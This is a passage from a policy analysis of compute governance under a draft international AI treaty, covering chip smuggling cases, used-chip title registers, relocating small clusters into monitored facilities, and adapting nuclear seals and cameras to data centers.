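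Some Blackwell chips did reach China. Bloomberg reports that two Chinese firms installed them in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), the server maker Gigabyte has said that a server found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia. Gigabyte could trace the server to Malaysia from its records, but the sale there does not explain how it got to Shanghai.

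The system held 72 Blackwell chips and served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). At the treaty's price, the chips would be worth about $5.6 million. Either they were worth far more in China or the lender also had other security. Loan papers are worth searching either way, because a borrower who pledges chips as collateral has to describe them to the lender, even while hiding them from a regulator.

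| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs | Customs data from two countries | Well documented |
| Nvidia saw far fewer | Unnamed sources | Reported |
| BIS carried out a check in June 2025 | Joint statement by two US departments | Established, without a published count |
| The Indonesian site had racks but no GPUs | One anonymous official | Reported |
| A 72-chip system went from Malaysia to Shanghai | Gigabyte's account of its shipment | Strong evidence for that system only |
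| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US suspicions and the Indonesian official's account | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

### The inquiry into Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

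Critics also questioned the government's conduct. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. According to the joint statement, the change came because the Justice Department was taking the lead. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither shows that Nvidia broke the law.

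On November 23, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which bars them from buying American AI chips without a license. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but the rule does not state that a diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census now could show which chips are left, but it would be much more useful if there were a count from June 2025 to compare it with.

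Megaspeed's landlords have begun to remove it. In April, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres had replaced Megaspeed with another tenant at a Malaysian site. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that a second landlord, DayOne, is ending a lease for 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 chips judging by CoreWeave's figures. The landlords' caution is understandable, but an eviction forces chips to be moved when investigators most need them to stay where they are. A chip regime should require a full count before a suspected holder's equipment leaves the building.

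### Rules for dealers, repairers and scrap

The draft treaty's register lists only covered clusters, so a server sold from a large cluster to a small buyer would disappear from it. A separate title record could track every data-center AI chip, however few its owner held. A sale would take legal effect only when the record showed the new owner. Liquidators and lenders would have the same duty as any other seller from the day they took control of the chips.

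Only licensed dealers should arrange sales, and online marketplaces should refuse listings from anyone else. A dealer who could lose a license has more reason to be careful than a one-time seller. US export rules already give sellers some of the duties a dealer would have. Avellar and Grunewald explain that an exporter who sees a warning sign must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. They also recommend software that searches company filings for hidden links between a buyer and a prohibited firm. Such screening works only before a sale, so the dealer should also confirm delivery.

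Before each sale, the dealer would check the chips against a list of stolen and missing ones. Publishing that list would be a mistake, because a forger could use it to choose serial numbers that were not on it. Dealers should instead submit one serial number at a time and receive a yes or no. These inquiries could also help locate missing chips, since someone who asks about one may have it. Buyers who report having a missing chip in good faith need some protection from loss, or they will not report it.

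Repairers should check the same list and keep the same repair log as operators. They should return dead parts to the owner or send them for destruction, not sell them as spares. In the earlier balance example, owners declared 1,090,000 chips. If 1 percent of those died each year and nobody destroyed the dead ones, about 33,000 would pile up in three years, nearly as many as the 36,900 chips that were missing.

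The treaty's Article V keeps dead chips on the register until their destruction is certified, which gives owners a reason to have them destroyed. The obvious way to cheat is to put a working chip's label on a dead module bought elsewhere, have the dead module destroyed and keep the working chip unregistered. A key check would not reveal the switch, because a dead chip cannot use its key. Inspectors could reduce the risk by having owners report failures within days, while logs still show when the chip last replied. They should try to restart a sample of the reportedly dead chips and compare board numbers with the repair log. They should then watch the shredding and keep the destroyed chips' keys on the missing list, so that any later reply using one of those keys would expose the fraud.

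### One used server, from seller to buyer

Suppose leasing company B, from the sample register entry, sells one of the eight-chip H100 servers in Rotterdam to a Dutch university.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator has all eight chips prove their identity and gives the dealer the results and the repair log |
| 2 | The dealer checks the missing list, the owner's title and any lender's claim |
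| 2 | The dealer checks the university's identity, address and existing chips |
| 3 | The Dutch government notifies the technical body, and the university pays into an escrow account |
| 17 | With the technical body's approval, a courier collects the server in a sealed crate |
| 18 | The university checks the seal, has the chips prove their identity again and confirms receipt |
| 18 | The title record changes, and the dealer releases the money |

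The university already has one such server in the same building. With the second server, it has 16 H100-equivalents, the most it can have without forming a covered cluster, and the dealer should warn it that one more chip would exceed that limit. If one of the eight chips were dead, the dealer would identify it by its labels, and the university would take over the duty to account for it.

If the crate never arrived, the seller would not be paid and the eight chips would go on the missing list the next day, whereas no such deadline applied to Megaspeed's missing Blackwell chips.

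### Building a cluster from small purchases

A developer could follow all these steps and still assemble a forbidden cluster. Suppose it sets up ten companies, and each buys two used eight-chip H100 servers, too few to count as a covered cluster. If the developer moves all the servers into one warehouse, it has 160 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. With 63 such companies, it would need twelve days.

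A dealer who sold to one of the companies would notice nothing unusual. The title record could reveal the connection between the buyers if it showed that they shared a parent company, bank account, delivery address or repair technician. Networking equipment is another clue, because a company with two servers has little use for the fast switches that connect twenty. Moving the servers would also require notices, so a developer who skipped them would commit an offense before training began.

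Power use is weaker evidence at this size. The 160 chips would draw about 235 kilowatts, less than half the level at which the European Union requires a data center to report. Malaysia plans to use data centers' power consumption to catch smugglers, but *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware) warns that chips' power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. A low reading may only mean the servers are idle.

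American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that limit is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A chip law could similarly add up each ultimate owner's purchases over a year and make it an offense to split them to avoid the threshold. This would raise some false alarms, since ten departments of one university might each buy two servers for unrelated work, but a visit or a video call could usually resolve them.

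### The cost to lawful trade

The title system would cost the most, relative to price, for cheap old chips. Suppose the Rotterdam server sells for $120,000, used servers lose 30 percent of their value each year, and the dealer's checks cost $1,500. The 17-day wait costs about $2,000 in lost value, so the total is 3 percent of the price. For an old A100 server worth $20,000, the total would be 9 percent. Small laboratories and universities buy such machines because they cannot afford new ones.

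Custody rules would affect prices more than paperwork would. If large lots of used chips could go only to monitored facilities, sellers would have fewer buyers and get lower prices. Lenders would then lend less against new chips. Lenders can react quickly to uncertainty. Bankers in Malaysia said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

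Low lawful prices also help smugglers, who can buy more cheaply and sell at the same black-market price. To limit this, a government could subsidize dealers' fees on old chips and approve routine domestic sales as soon as the notice period ends. It could also offer to buy unwanted chips for destruction, at a price too low to encourage stockpiling. Under export control, most of the burden could fall on sales that cross a border or go to foreign-owned buyers. A halt would leave less room for exemptions, because a domestic buyer could break the rule as easily as a foreign one.

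## Moving chips into monitored facilities

The draft treaty would make thousands of owners move chips they do not want to sell. Scher and colleagues would leave data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents where they are, provided operators can add the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to larger facilities. Their owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

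There is no fixed rule for clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips. A sensible approach is to treat them like large sites and move the chips only if inspectors cannot secure the building. Inspectors must also be able to reach the site, and Article V suggests a limit of 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The best reason to move small clusters is to save inspectors' time, because Article VII calls for continuous verification on site. Staffing one post day and night takes about five and a half people, if each works 200 eight-hour days a year. The invented list of sites used earlier has 12,000 small clusters, which would need about 66,000 inspectors, costing more than $16 billion a year. If the same chips were in 300 large data centers, about 1,650 inspectors could watch them for about $410 million a year. Cameras could replace many inspectors, but someone has to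 maintain the cameras and respond to alarms, which is also easier at 300 sites.

### The timetable

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the rules soonest.

| Deadline | H100-equivalents | Main step | Time for the smallest such cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Monitoring starts on site | 1.2 days |
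| Day 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Authorities have found these clusters and are monitoring them | 11.7 days |
| Day 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Monitoring is in place and relocation is under way | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | Authorities find the remaining clusters | 2 years |

Before day 1, governments would need to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, prepare buildings for relocated chips, install cameras and devices that limit bandwidth, and train staff. On day 1, officials and international inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips.

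Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its row could complete a forbidden training run, so larger clusters in the same row could finish one well before the deadline. A cluster of 900 H100s, for example, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days but would have until day 100. As a precaution, governments could order owners to disconnect the fast links between servers until inspectors arrive, since a single eight-chip server would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could not confirm that an owner had obeyed until they visited.

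The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every covered cluster, but the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. Only Article V would bind governments, so a government that followed the timetable could be in violation from day 121.

Scher and colleagues concede that a staged approach would give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. An owner given two years to move 90 H100s could also sell them abroad a few at a time. But if everything had to move in 120 days, a missing crate would be easy to overlook among so many shipments. If there were 12,000 clusters and each move took two inspectors three days, 600 inspectors would be escorting chips at any one time. Spread over two years, the same work would take about 100 inspectors.

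Both risks would be smaller if the provisional list suggested earlier were due after 30 days and governments then had up to two years to move the chips on it. Once inspectors have the serial numbers and have checked that the chips are there, a late deadline for moving them helps someone who wants to hide chips much less than a late deadline for declaring them would.

Nobody knows how many moves there would be. Scher and colleagues fit a curve to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* to estimate how quickly monitoring would spread. Those data cover only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, so the number of small clusters is largely a guess.

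### How a move would work

The fictional Rotterdam cluster in the sample register entry has 512 H100s in 64 servers, so it would have to move. The chips can keep running during the 14-day notice period.

On the day of departure, the operator stops all jobs and backs up the data. Inspectors authenticate every working chip, identify dead ones by their labels, and compare the results with the register. Staff pack the servers into crates, which the inspectors seal and number.

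An inspector travels with the chips. Article V allows the technical body to demand chain-of-custody records, so each person who takes charge of the crates should sign for them. The article also gives inspectors access to transport hubs, where a crate could go missing during a change of vehicle. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the fewer chips a violation requires, the easier it is to acquire them in transit.

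At the destination, inspectors examine the seals before anyone opens a crate. They count the servers, watch staff install them and repeat the identity check. Both identity checks should cover all 512 chips, because a sample could easily miss the loss of a single server. If a chip counted at departure is missing on arrival, it disappeared on the way, and the seals and signatures help inspectors work out where.

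### The cost of moving 512 chips

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 510 to 750 kilowatts | Low figure: Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100s. High figure: CoreWeave's filings |
| Racks | 16 or 64 | Four servers or one per rack, at 10 kilowatts each |
| Weight | About 8 metric tons | 130 kilograms per server |
| Downtime | 10 days | Assumption |
| Lost use | $250,000 | Assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour |
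| Packing, transport and insurance | $100,000 | Assumption |
| Hosting | $1.5 million a year | Assumed price of $200 a month per kilowatt, for 640 kilowatts |

On these assumptions, the first year would cost about $1.9 million, or 12 percent of the chips' value at the treaty's price. The net cost would be lower, because the owner would no longer pay for space, electricity and cooling at the old site. The first-year cost depends most on the hosting price. It would be about $1.1 million at $100 per kilowatt and about $2.7 million at $300.

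The number of racks depends on how much power and cooling the new building can provide per rack. The cluster could fit in 16 racks at 40 kilowatts each, but would need 64 at 10 kilowatts. Moving the servers in two batches would keep half the cluster running but would require a second escort.

The space needed for the small clusters depends on how many chips they hold. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could easily have declared, which would leave about 1 percent elsewhere. In the invented list, small clusters make up 6 percent. On these shares, between 400,000 and 2.4 million of the world's about 40 million H100-equivalents would have to move. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they would need 0.5 to 3 gigawatts.

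Governments could not count on new construction to provide that much power by day 120. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. But data centers are opening all the time. If sales grew as projected earlier, makers sold about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a month in 2026, and owners had to find room for nearly all of them. Reserving the new space that opens in a month or two for relocated chips would probably be enough worldwide. Local shortages are still likely because the available space would be too far away for some owners, such as a hospital in Rotterdam offered space in Texas.

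### Cases that do not fit

A hospital may want to keep patient records in its own building, and the law may require it to. Staff could remove or erase the servers' drives before the servers go to a monitored facility. Where the law allows, the hospital could then send encrypted data to the chips for each job and have it deleted afterward. A 10-gigabit line can carry about 100 terabytes a day, but the treaty lets the technical body restrict bandwidth to prevent training. The hospital would therefore need to agree on a workable limit first.

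Companies will worry about who runs the new building, especially if it belongs to a competitor. Letting owners choose among several monitored hosts would help. Newer Nvidia chips can also process data in a protected mode meant to hide it from the host. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Classified clusters are better left in separate buildings, because moving them into shared ones would bring foreign inspectors close to secret work every day. Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries may find this unfair. Inspectors would also have less access to the chips that most worry a rival government.

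Some chips are built into larger machines, such as scientific instruments or self-driving cars. Because the treaty adds up the chips at each location, a depot with 65 self-driving cars would be a covered cluster if each car's computer counted as an AI chip and equaled a quarter of an H100. The treaty's annex on AI chips, which is not yet written, could exempt chips that are built into equipment and have no fast outside connection. Large instruments could stay where they are, and inspectors could seal their computer cabinets.

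Many data centers mix AI chips with ordinary servers. Article V discourages this because it makes it harder to check how the chips are used, but Scher and colleagues admit that separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. Putting the AI servers in a locked cage with their own power meter would be a reasonable compromise.

A country with no suitable data center could send its chips to a neighbor. It would then depend on the neighbor to keep them running and to return them if either country left the treaty. It could instead build one small monitored room near the capital's airport, since the treaty sets no minimum size for a facility. For a country with only a few dozen chips, the room is probably the better choice.

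### Alternatives to moving

Governments could monitor small clusters where they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checks on AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. In one version, governments would install single-purpose verification devices in data centers and build a facility that both sides trust to run checks without revealing private data. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion. These devices would suit large sites, which would remain in place anyway. Small sites would also need someone to protect the devices from tampering.

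Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. Such a group could run a finished model but could not usefully join a larger training run. Installing the limits would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would not have to see any code. Under this treaty, a group of 128 would be too large, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months.

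Controls fitted to each chip might eventually make relocation unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart think one type, a secure processor beside the AI chip, could be ready to retrofit in less than two years. Scher and colleagues expect stronger controls to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to retrofit, provided governments already know where the chips are. Under either estimate, chips would have to stay in custody until the controls were installed.

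*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, would go further. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, software would eventually let either country halt the chips at any time, and cruder kill switches would be used until the software was ready. Each side could then protect itself without the other's consent, but a rival, or a hacker who stole the codes, could also shut down a hospital's computers.

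Under Article VII, chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the most reliable fallback, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Chips that are switched off can also be stored in a warehouse until a data center has room. But crated servers are easy to steal, and if the 512 H100s lost 30 percent of their value a year, they would lose $4.8 million in a year of storage and earn nothing.

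Destroying the chips would be the hardest step to reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They reject destruction because the world would lose the AI services it already has, and because they think tracking and monitoring can work. Destruction would also leave undeclared chips in place and make each of them more valuable.

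Kokotajlo proposes destroying only the data centers built after an agreement, and only if the agreement collapses. A new race would then start with roughly as much computing power as the old one, rather than ten or a hundred times more.

### A short path back to training

If a state expelled the inspectors, the chips in its monitored facilities would still work. A site the size of the Abilene campus, with 510,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over two days and 10^27 FLOP in 23 days. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, based on how quickly a country that already had the chips could build a data center for them, but a state whose chips were already installed in a monitored data center would not need to build one.

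Consolidating chips could create a new danger by making it easier to combine them. Suppose a country has 200 separate clusters of 50 H100s. Each cluster would need 234 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but all 10,000 chips networked together in one hall could do it in 28 hours. The facility should therefore keep each owner's servers on a separate network with a slow outside link, so that anyone combining them would first have to rewire the hall in front of the inspectors.

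The time available to respond could also shrink as the agreement aged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly resumes development while the leader remains paused. The country needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. If the leader took nine months to detect the violation and restart, it could respond in time to a violation at the start but not to one a year later.

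Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving working chips in place may let a state break the rules too quickly. But they argue that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the rules, should be enough to stop a rogue state. That is plausible for a small country facing the United States and China together. It is much less reassuring if the violator is the United States or China, because each has a veto in the Executive Council, so the other could have only sanctions or force left to use.

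Scher and colleagues want the sites to be easy to disable, as a deterrent, but do not require them to be far from cities. This is partly because they think other states could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage. Cutting its power might do little harm, but bombing it could kill people nearby. An enemy in an unrelated war could also attack the data centers to damage the economy.

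Relocating small clusters would add little to this danger, because the large campuses are already visible from space and the relocated chips would be only 1 to 6 percent of the world's computing power. The loss of resilience would be a bigger problem. A hospital that once had its own servers would lose its AI tools if someone attacked a campus 100 kilometers away. Governments could spread relocated chips over many medium-sized facilities instead of the largest campuses, but they would need more inspectors.

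## Keeping chips under seal and camera: methods from nuclear safeguards

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a monitored facility, the count stays valid only as long as nobody can move a chip unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium. Between visits, they rely on containment and surveillance, meaning seals, barriers and cameras that record any access. If the record has no gaps, they have "continuity of knowledge" and can trust an old count without repeating it.

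An older IAEA tally lists more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Richter (2008) stresses in *Containment and Surveillance* that such devices can only indicate a possible diversion. A broken seal shows that someone could have reached the material but doesn't prove that any is missing, so inspectors still have to recount it or check a sample.

### Seals, cameras and lasers

A seal reveals that a container has been opened but does not lock it. Inspectors also have to examine the container itself, because a thief could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. The IAEA can scan a container's surface with a laser and compare the dents and pits with an earlier scan, which would reveal cutting and rewelding.

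| Device | What it detects | How inspectors know it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Metal seal | Opening of a wire loop | Scratches and solder marks inside the cap match earlier photographs |
| Newer passive seal | Opening of a wire loop | A handheld reader checks patterns etched into the parts |
| Fiber-optic seal | Opening of a fiber loop | The random pattern of fiber ends matches a photograph |
| Electronic seal | Every opening and closing, with the time | It signs its messages with secret keys |
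| Surveillance camera | Movement in view | It signs each image inside a sealed core |
| Laser curtain | Objects entering a marked zone | Tamper-proof housing and an encrypted link |
| Portal monitor | Restricted items passing an exit | Inspectors test it with a known sample |
| Design verification | Undeclared rooms and exits | Inspectors compare the building with its plans themselves |

IAEA inspectors have used a metal seal since the 1960s, which they have to cut off and take to Vienna to check. Its replacement, which the agency planned to use more widely from 2023, is no larger than a coin, and inspectors can check it on the spot. This saves a lot of work, since the agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

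The electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second. The IAEA's 2011 equipment manual reports no known way to splice the fiber between pulses. A layer of fine wires lines the seal's housing, and if someone drills through it, the seal erases its keys and can no longer sign messages. A backup battery that lasts about ten years keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys.

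The agency's Next Generation Surveillance System, which it began to introduce in 2012, can take a picture every second. Inspectors set the interval so that any item being removed would appear in at least two pictures, enough to show which way it is moving. Every night the agency collects status reports from the systems it monitors remotely, so it should learn of a failed camera within a day.

A laser curtain is a set of scanners that measure the distance to everything around them several times a second. *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2021) describes one prepared for a trial at a spent-fuel store in Gundremmingen, Germany. German stores were due to hold more than 1,000 casks, each with two seals that inspectors must check despite high radiation. The casks have a second seal because nobody wants to open them to remeasure the fuel. In such cases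 the IAEA uses two independent devices so that no single fault or trick can defeat both.

Portal monitors and design verification help prevent items from leaving a site undetected. At most nuclear plants, a portal monitor is a radiation detector at a door, but Baker describes a version for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 people beside the other's missile plants to search anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. For design verification, a state submits its floor plans, and inspectors check the building against them during and after construction to make sure no hidden exit bypasses the cameras.

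### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Inspectors can lose count of equipment when monitoring is interrupted, as happened in Iran. Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA continuously monitored the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in February 2021. Iran also began withholding the workshop cameras' recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. From then on, the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

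Inspectors could still check the uranium itself, and they kept visiting declared sites until June 2025, although UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) gives the impression that they had been shut out of the country entirely. They stopped because of the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency's last estimate was that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. PBS News reports that this could be enough for ten bombs.

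Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August, according to a report by the IAEA (2026), and after an agreement signed in Cairo in September they visited most of the undamaged sites. But by November they had not entered any of the seven damaged sites, Israel National News reported. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived the strikes and that Iran had declared the Cairo agreement void.

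In February 2026 the agency reported that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In its next report, quoted in The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, the agency said that its loss of access for nearly a year was a proliferation concern. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, later told its board that the agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, The Jerusalem Post reported.

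To rebuild the record, the IAEA (2025) asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged sites. The agency's board wants locations, quantities, chemical forms, enrichment levels and a centrifuge inventory (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors would then have to measure what is there. If they found less than 440.9 kilograms, they would struggle to tell whether the strikes had destroyed the rest or someone had removed it.

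A chip count would be easier to restore. Inspectors could return after a year, verify each newer chip's identity and know exactly which were missing. But if someone had bombed the building, the owner could claim that the missing chips had burned.

Inspectors also could not recover what the chips had computed in the meantime, so even a short gap matters. The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium about once a month, but at the efficiency assumed earlier, a campus with 510,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 33 minutes.

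### Fitting the devices to a data center

| Level | Device | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A tag of reflective particles in brittle glue, bridging the module and its board | Someone has lifted the module | Heat or an ordinary repair may damage it |
| Server | Passive seal on the cover | Someone has opened the cover | An inspector must visit to read it |
| Rack | Electronic seal on the doors | When the doors opened and closed | Someone could remove a side panel |
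| Room | Cameras and a laser curtain | People and equipment moving | Cannot follow a single chip |
| Building | Searches at exits; checks of the plans | Equipment leaving; hidden exits | A chip module fits in a bag |

The IAEA was developing the particle tags for welds on nuclear containers. They would be most useful on older chips without keys.

The fictional Rotterdam cluster has 512 H100s in 16 racks. An electronic seal works with more than a kilometer of fiber, so inspectors could thread one fiber through all 16 racks, but then any repair would break the seal on every chip. With a seal on each rack, opening one door would unseal only 32 chips. Up to 32 electronic seals can share one connection, so inspectors could easily read all 16 remotely.

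Rack seals would be harder to manage worldwide. The invented site list used earlier has 15 million H100-equivalents at its 310 largest sites. If these were all H100s, with 32 to a rack, they would need nearly 470,000 rack seals, about 20 times the number in the IAEA's older tally. At the largest campuses, inspectors would probably have to seal whole rooms or cages instead and accept a much bigger recount whenever something went wrong.

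The outer levels need more adaptation. A laser curtain accurate to 3 centimeters would detect a technician walking in, but not a chip module in the technician's bag. Monitors at the missile plants could ignore small objects, but guards at a data center would have to search every bag and toolbox. A radiation detector would not help them find chips. Baker also suggests placing cameras in rooms that are supposed to contain no chips, and using microphones to detect the sound of secret construction.

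### A repair at two in the morning

Sequeira and colleagues expect the German nuclear casks to stay almost undisturbed for decades, but chips fail regularly. On a campus with 510,000 H100s, technicians would replace about six chips a day at the lowest failure rate mentioned earlier (0.45 percent a year) and about 126 a day at 9 percent.

Suppose the board under the eight chips in one Rotterdam server fails at night. The simplest response is to wait for an inspector. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving the server idle for eight hours costs $128, far less than keeping an inspector on duty. Operators should therefore normally wait, except for urgent work and faults that could damage other equipment, such as a coolant leak.

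If the hospital that rents the server cannot wait for an inspector, someone else has to open the rack. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that the IAEA lets operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both. Under that rule, the operator's technicians could open the rack at night and an inspector could reseal it in the morning.

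| Time | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The operator asks the inspectors' duty officer for permission | Server number and fault |
| 2:20 | The duty officer reads the rack seal remotely and tests the cameras | Proof that the rack has stayed closed |
| 2:30 | Two technicians open the rack and cut the server's own seal | Opening time; the cut seal, in a numbered bag |
| 2:45 | They move the eight chip modules to a new board, on camera | Numbers of both boards and all eight modules |
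| 3:30 | They restart the server, and every chip in the rack proves its identity | 32 signed replies |
| 9:00 | An inspector examines the old board and the cut seal, repeats the identity check and attaches new seals | New seal numbers |

The recount covers 32 chips because the open door gave access to all four servers in the rack. The other 480 chips need no check because their seals stayed closed. The inspector should disconnect each server from the network before repeating the identity check, in case a dummy relayed the replies during the night.

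The rack has no seal between 2:30 and 9:00, so the cameras and the laser curtain have to monitor it together. If both failed, inspectors should check all 32 chips in person and open an inquiry. After a similar failure in a room with thousands of chips, they could start with a random sample, as they would on an ordinary visit.

Scher and Thiergart mention that future chips could be protected by an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. One clumsy repair could then ruin equipment in this server worth $250,000 at the treaty's price. It would be better for the enclosure to erase a key, as the electronic seal does. The chip would still work, although inspectors would have to identify it some other way and register it again.

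### Where chips differ from uranium

Seals and cameras give good evidence of where chips are but almost none of what they compute. Uranium cannot be enriched while it is sealed in a drum, but the owner of chips in a sealed server can use them for a forbidden training run by sending instructions remotely, without breaking a seal or appearing on camera.

Seals can still limit what chips can do. Inspectors could seal unused network ports and cable trays so that nobody could link separate groups of chips without leaving a trace. They could also seal the circuit breakers of racks that are supposed to be off. A room of switched-off chips is the closest equivalent to a nuclear store, and according to the IAEA's manual, cameras work best in storage areas where little happens.

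For chips in use, Baker and colleagues propose adding devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power use. Inspectors would compare the results with the operator's declared work and look for unexplained computing time. Seals and cameras would protect these devices from tampering. Baker and colleagues list several parts of such a system that still need development, including tamper-proof server enclosures.

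Chips are also harder to monitor than nuclear fuel because they emit no radiation. A detector can confirm that fuel is passing a checkpoint without anyone opening its container, but a camera in a data center records only metal boxes, and the Super Micro case showed how easily those could be dummies. To rule out dummies, inspectors would still need the power and identity checks they use on visits, which for switched-off chips means starting up a few at random. Baker adds that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while AI chips have no obvious equivalent.

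### Cameras and equipment that neither side trusts

An operator can hide screens and cabling during an inspector's visit, but a camera that runs all the time could record them. Inspectors could point cameras at doors and aisles and use the laser curtain to monitor the racks, since it records shapes but not what is on a screen. The curtain could then turn on a camera only when something enters a marked zone, so that fewer images are taken that could reveal a secret. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of images by a factor of up to 20. The reduction would be smaller in a busy data hall.

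The IAEA encrypts its images and generally does not give detailed data to individual governments. An American company might still not want Chinese inspectors to keep footage of its data center. The images could instead stay in the building, encrypted so that no one could view them unless both sides agreed. The operator could then block an investigation by refusing, so the treaty should make refusal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues raise this option for uncooperative parties in general.

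Each side will also suspect the other's equipment. An operator may fear that the inspectors' camera contains a hidden radio, while inspectors may fear that a camera supplied by the operator replays old footage. In US-Soviet arms inspections, the host often provided some of the equipment, and the inspectors could test it against known standards.

Joint authentication would go further. The two sides would agree on a camera design and order a batch. Each side would take apart a random sample, and they would install the rest under seals from both sides. The IAEA designed its newer cameras so that several inspectorates can share one. An outside technician can replace parts without affecting the signatures, because the sensitive electronics are in the sealed core.

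Dismantling a sample of the cameras would probably expose a bug built into every one, but not a bug hidden in a single unit. An operator who took apart ten of 200 cameras would have only a 5 percent chance of finding the one that was bugged. Drawing lots to decide where each camera goes would at least stop the other side from deliberately placing the bugged one in the most sensitive room.

A camera's connection to the outside is another risk, because a spy among the staff could use it to send out a stolen AI model. A camera that transmits one 100-kilobyte image every second sends 8.6 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a spy could send out a 700-gigabyte model, disguised as images, in 81 days. If the camera could send only a twentieth as much, the theft would take more than four years.

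## Searching for undeclared chips

Seals and cameras cover only chips that inspectors already know about. If an owner never declared a cluster, its chips can keep running even when every declared site passes every check.

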